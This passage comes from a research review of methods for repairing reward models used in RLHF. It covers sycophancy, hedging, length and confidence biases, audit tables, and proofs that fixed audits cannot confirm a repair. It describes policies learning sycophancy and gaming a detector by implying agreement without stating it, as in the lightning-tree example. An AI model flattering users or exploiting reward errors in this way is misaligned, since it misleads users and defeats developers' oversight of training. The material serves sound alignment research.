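Both versions only prevent an increase, so a policy that was sycophantic before training stays sycophantic. They also require a way to detect agreement and labels that identify false claims. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their penalty in training. As evidence that the approach can work, they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who used a linear probe, a weighted sum of a network's internal activations, to detect agreement. Subtracting the probe's output from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

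A detector could become less reliable during training. Shapira and colleagues warn that people often imply their views, that neutrality is hard to distinguish from mild endorsement, and that optimization may exploit the detector's errors. For example, a policy might learn to write "Many people feel safer near a tree that has already been hit", which encourages the user without stating agreement.

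### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues edit the reward model itself. To remove its penalty on hedging, they recorded its final-layer activations, the list of numbers from which it calculates the score, for hedged and direct versions of the same answers. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that represents hedging. The edit, called null-space projection, removes that direction from the activation h of every new answer:

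$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

At α = 1, the edit removes the entire component along p. If an answer has a component of 2 along the hedging direction and the reward model subtracts 0.7 points per unit, the edit raises the answer's score by 1.4 points. The edit doesn't require retraining the reward model, and the researchers used only about 500 to 1,200 examples per dataset to find the hedging direction.

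The table gives results for two of the five reward models. The last row covers questions that the reward model got wrong without any influence from the user.

| Test | AllenAI, before | AllenAI, after | Skywork Llama, before | Skywork Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded correct solution beats wrong one, math | 56% | 76% | 68% | 70% |
| Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong one, PlausibleQA | 63% | 77% | 8% | 76% |
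| Follows the user's wrong suggestion, math | 76% | 89% | 51% | 47% |
| Follows the user's right suggestion, math | 96% | 28% | 50% | 29% |

The edit worked best on hedging. Before the edit, hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Afterward, the loss was at most 1.8 points, and two of the five reward models gained accuracy. The edited models' preference for direct answers also depended more on whether they could identify the correct one. On PlausibleQA, the Skywork Llama model originally preferred the direct version of the correct answer 99% of the time when it could identify that answer and 87% of the time when it couldn't. After the edit, those rates were 74% and 23%.

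The edit for length nearly closed the AllenAI model's gap between padded and concise solutions. It also removed DeBERTa's preference for padding. But DeBERTa's accuracy on padded solutions then fell from 84% to 47%, about what guessing would give, because its earlier accuracy had come from that preference.

The edit was only partly successful at removing position bias, the tendency to favor an option because of its place in a list. In DeBERTa, the spread in accuracy across positions on math questions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, but in the Skywork Llama model it stayed at about 7.6.

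The edit worked poorly on sycophancy. It made the AllenAI reward model follow wrong suggestions on math more often and right suggestions much less often. The best results came from a mixed set of reasoning tasks, where the edit reduced how often the larger Skywork Qwen model followed wrong suggestions from 37% to 16%, but also reduced how often it followed right ones from 57% to 17%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the direction representing agreement also carries information the reward model needs.

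Some of this loss is unavoidable. A reward model that ignored the user would score zero on both measures, because the user's suggestion would never change its choice. A single direction for agreement doesn't distinguish agreeing with a true claim from agreeing with a false one, whereas Shapira and colleagues' penalty applies only to prompts labeled as false.

The edits had little effect on general accuracy. With the length, position, hedging and confidence edits combined, average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. But an edit can have different effects on different material. The researchers found the length direction in math solutions, where the AllenAI model penalized padding. On RewardBench 2, that model's scores already rose with length, and the edit strengthened the correlation from 0.37 to 0.44. Fein and colleagues see this as undoing an earlier overcorrection,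 but a developer worried about long-winded chat answers might consider it a new problem.

### Editing the reward head

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, leave the activations alone and change the reward head, the weights w that turn an activation h into a score. Their method covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. A small network learns to detect each attribute. The researchers then calculate C, the covariance between the activations and the detector's output over ordinary answers, and edit the weights:

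$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

At λ = 1, the new score is uncorrelated with the detector's output on those answers. For each attribute, the researchers choose the λ that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on held-out comparisons by more than two percentage points. Given a new dataset, the method selects up to four edits, based on how strongly the scores depend on each attribute and how much each edit would change the scores. This doesn't require knowing which answers people preferred.

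Liu and colleagues compared this with two ways of retraining the same reward models. One added matched pairs for the attributes to the original comparisons. The other, based on an earlier method called RRM, built extra pairs from the original data. The table shows how often the reward models chose the better answer, averaged over five models.

| Benchmark | Original | Retrained on matched pairs | RRM-style retraining | BiasReducer |
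|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 54.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.0% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 70.5% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The largest gain, on Arena-StyleConflict, is also the hardest to interpret. That benchmark contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and the other was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%, so the benchmark can't distinguish a model that has stopped favoring length from one that now penalizes it. RM-Bench-Hard has a similar weakness because its better answers always have the plainer style. One reward model gained 22.8 points there from an edit at λ = 1, compared with 9.2 points at the weaker setting that met the two-point limit.

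Results from training are more persuasive. Liu and colleagues trained two small policies with GRPO, using the original and edited RM-Mistral-7B in separate runs, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the answers. For a Llama policy, the sycophancy rating rose from 0.06 to 0.11 with the original reward and fell to 0.03 with the edited one, while quality was almost the same with both. Sycophancy followed the same pattern for a Qwen policy, and quality was higher with the edited reward.

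This seems to conflict with Fein and colleagues' failure to remove sycophancy with a linear edit, but their tests also measured whether useful agreement survived. Liu and colleagues define sycophancy as a preference for agreeing with or deferring to the user, whether or not the user's claims are true. The overall quality rating might not reflect the loss of some warranted agreement.

### Changing the data or the rubric

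Retraining on matched pairs is the most direct way to act on an audit, since the auditor has already written the pairs. In Liu and colleagues' tests, retraining raised RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy by 5.5 to 15 points across three benchmarks but lowered InternLM2's on two of them. BiasReducer did better on average, although a different mixture of pairs might have narrowed the difference.

Other changes to data have had mixed results. Leng and colleagues improved calibration by retraining on confidence scores, but curating comparisons to remove a preference for length seems to have overcorrected some newer reward models.

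There is less evidence on rubrics. The rubrics Bhattacharjee and colleagues used to suppress inappropriate agreement reduced it by only about one percentage point, and in that experiment they didn't try to repair a rubric that an audit had found faulty.

### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias can redirect optimization toward another. They trained a small Llama model using GRPO and the Skywork Llama reward model, which already penalizes hedging. In some runs, they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They did four runs at each setting.

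| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty worked, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their levels from before training, so the penalty caused the change. Sycophancy didn't change significantly. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change either, so an auditor who checked only that and length would have called the repair a success.

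The experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the fall in accuracy. A length penalty rewards a policy for dropping useful reasoning as well as hedges, and the missing reasoning could explain much of the 15-point loss.

Length may also be linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore indirectly favor endorsement.

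### Why a fixed audit can't confirm a repair

Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy trained on the repaired reward with one trained on the original. They sort the outcomes into five classes:

- **Successful mitigation:** true quality improves and no other unwanted trait changes. If another one does change, they call the result a contaminated success.
- **Bias substitution:** another unwanted trait changes and true quality doesn't improve.
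- **Overcorrection:** true quality falls, but no other unwanted trait changes.
- **Silent non-op:** neither true quality nor any other unwanted trait changes.
- **Audit-distribution sensitivity:** the same repair method falls into different classes depending on which audit answers the developer used to fit it.

The definitions count any change in another unwanted trait, even a decrease, so a "contaminated" success could be better than a clean one.

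The paper proves that no score calculated on a fixed set of audit answers can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. The proof keeps the audit answers, the reward and the repair the same and varies only the policy that the developer is about to train. Every audit score is then identical, but the results of training differ.

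A simplified example shows how. Suppose a reward gives b points per unit of length, and the repair removes them. For weak optimization, the effect of the repair on any other trait is approximately

$$-\beta\, b\;\mathrm{Cov}(\text{trait},\, \text{length})$$

where the covariance is over the starting policy's own answers. (The formula is exact if the traits jointly follow a bell curve and the reward is a weighted sum of them.) With β = 1 and b = 0.5, four starting policies give four outcomes:

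| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with true quality | Change in confidence | Change in true quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.1 | Success |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 | Contaminated success |
| −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the policy's shorter answers tend to be more confident and worse, so removing the reward for length produces more answers of that kind. The audit answers don't come from the policy, so they can't be used to measure how length, confidence and quality vary together in the policy's answers.

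The theorem shows that an audit *can* mislead in this way, but not how often it does. It also applies only to audits that use fixed benchmarks. If an auditor instead sampled enough answers from the policy that the developer will train, and had a measure of their true quality, the auditor could in principle predict the outcome of training by reweighting those answers, although rare high-scoring answers would make the prediction unreliable.

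Ranking tests also can't detect a change in the reward's scale, even when the policy is known. Under a fixed drift penalty, that scale affects how strongly training optimizes the reward, and repairs often change it. In one of the Skywork models in Fein and colleagues' study, the hedging edit reduced the average reward difference between preferred and rejected answers from 20.2 points to 5.2. A policy trained on the edited reward might look less biased simply because training had changed it less. GRPO largely avoids this problem by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

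### Auditing again during training

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that an auditor can identify the outcome with additional answers from two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the repaired reward. The auditor measures each unwanted trait and the true quality in both sets of answers and compares the averages. The proof is short because the outcome classes are defined by differences between the two policies.

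Researchers have rarely tested published repairs this way. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers and found none with enough evidence to establish a clean success. Twelve reported better quality in a policy's answers but did not track the other traits the test requires. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. Those five include the paper by Fein and colleagues, whose method improved quality with four of five reward models when Lamparth and colleagues retested it.

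They also retested a published length correction by Huang and colleagues. With all prompts pooled, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But when they compared answers to the same prompt, as best-of-N and GRPO do, all four newer reward models tended to give shorter answers higher rewards after the correction on a set of general instructions. In three of them, the correlation was stronger than before.

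Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repaired reward with best-of-N or a short training run, on at least two starting policies from different model families. They suggest tracking at least length, confidence, sycophancy, correctness and the scale of the reward. A short training run with the intended algorithm is the better check, because best-of-N and training can move a trait in opposite directions.

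One check at the start isn't enough, because the relevant covariances change as the policy changes. An auditor could save the policies trained on the original and repaired rewards at several points in training, then compare their answers to the same prompts. If confidence rose only under the repaired reward, the developer could stop training before accuracy fell much further. This comparison can rule out substitution only among the traits the auditor measures. To look for other traits, the auditor could have a language model read answers from both policies and propose differences, then measure those differences on new prompts.
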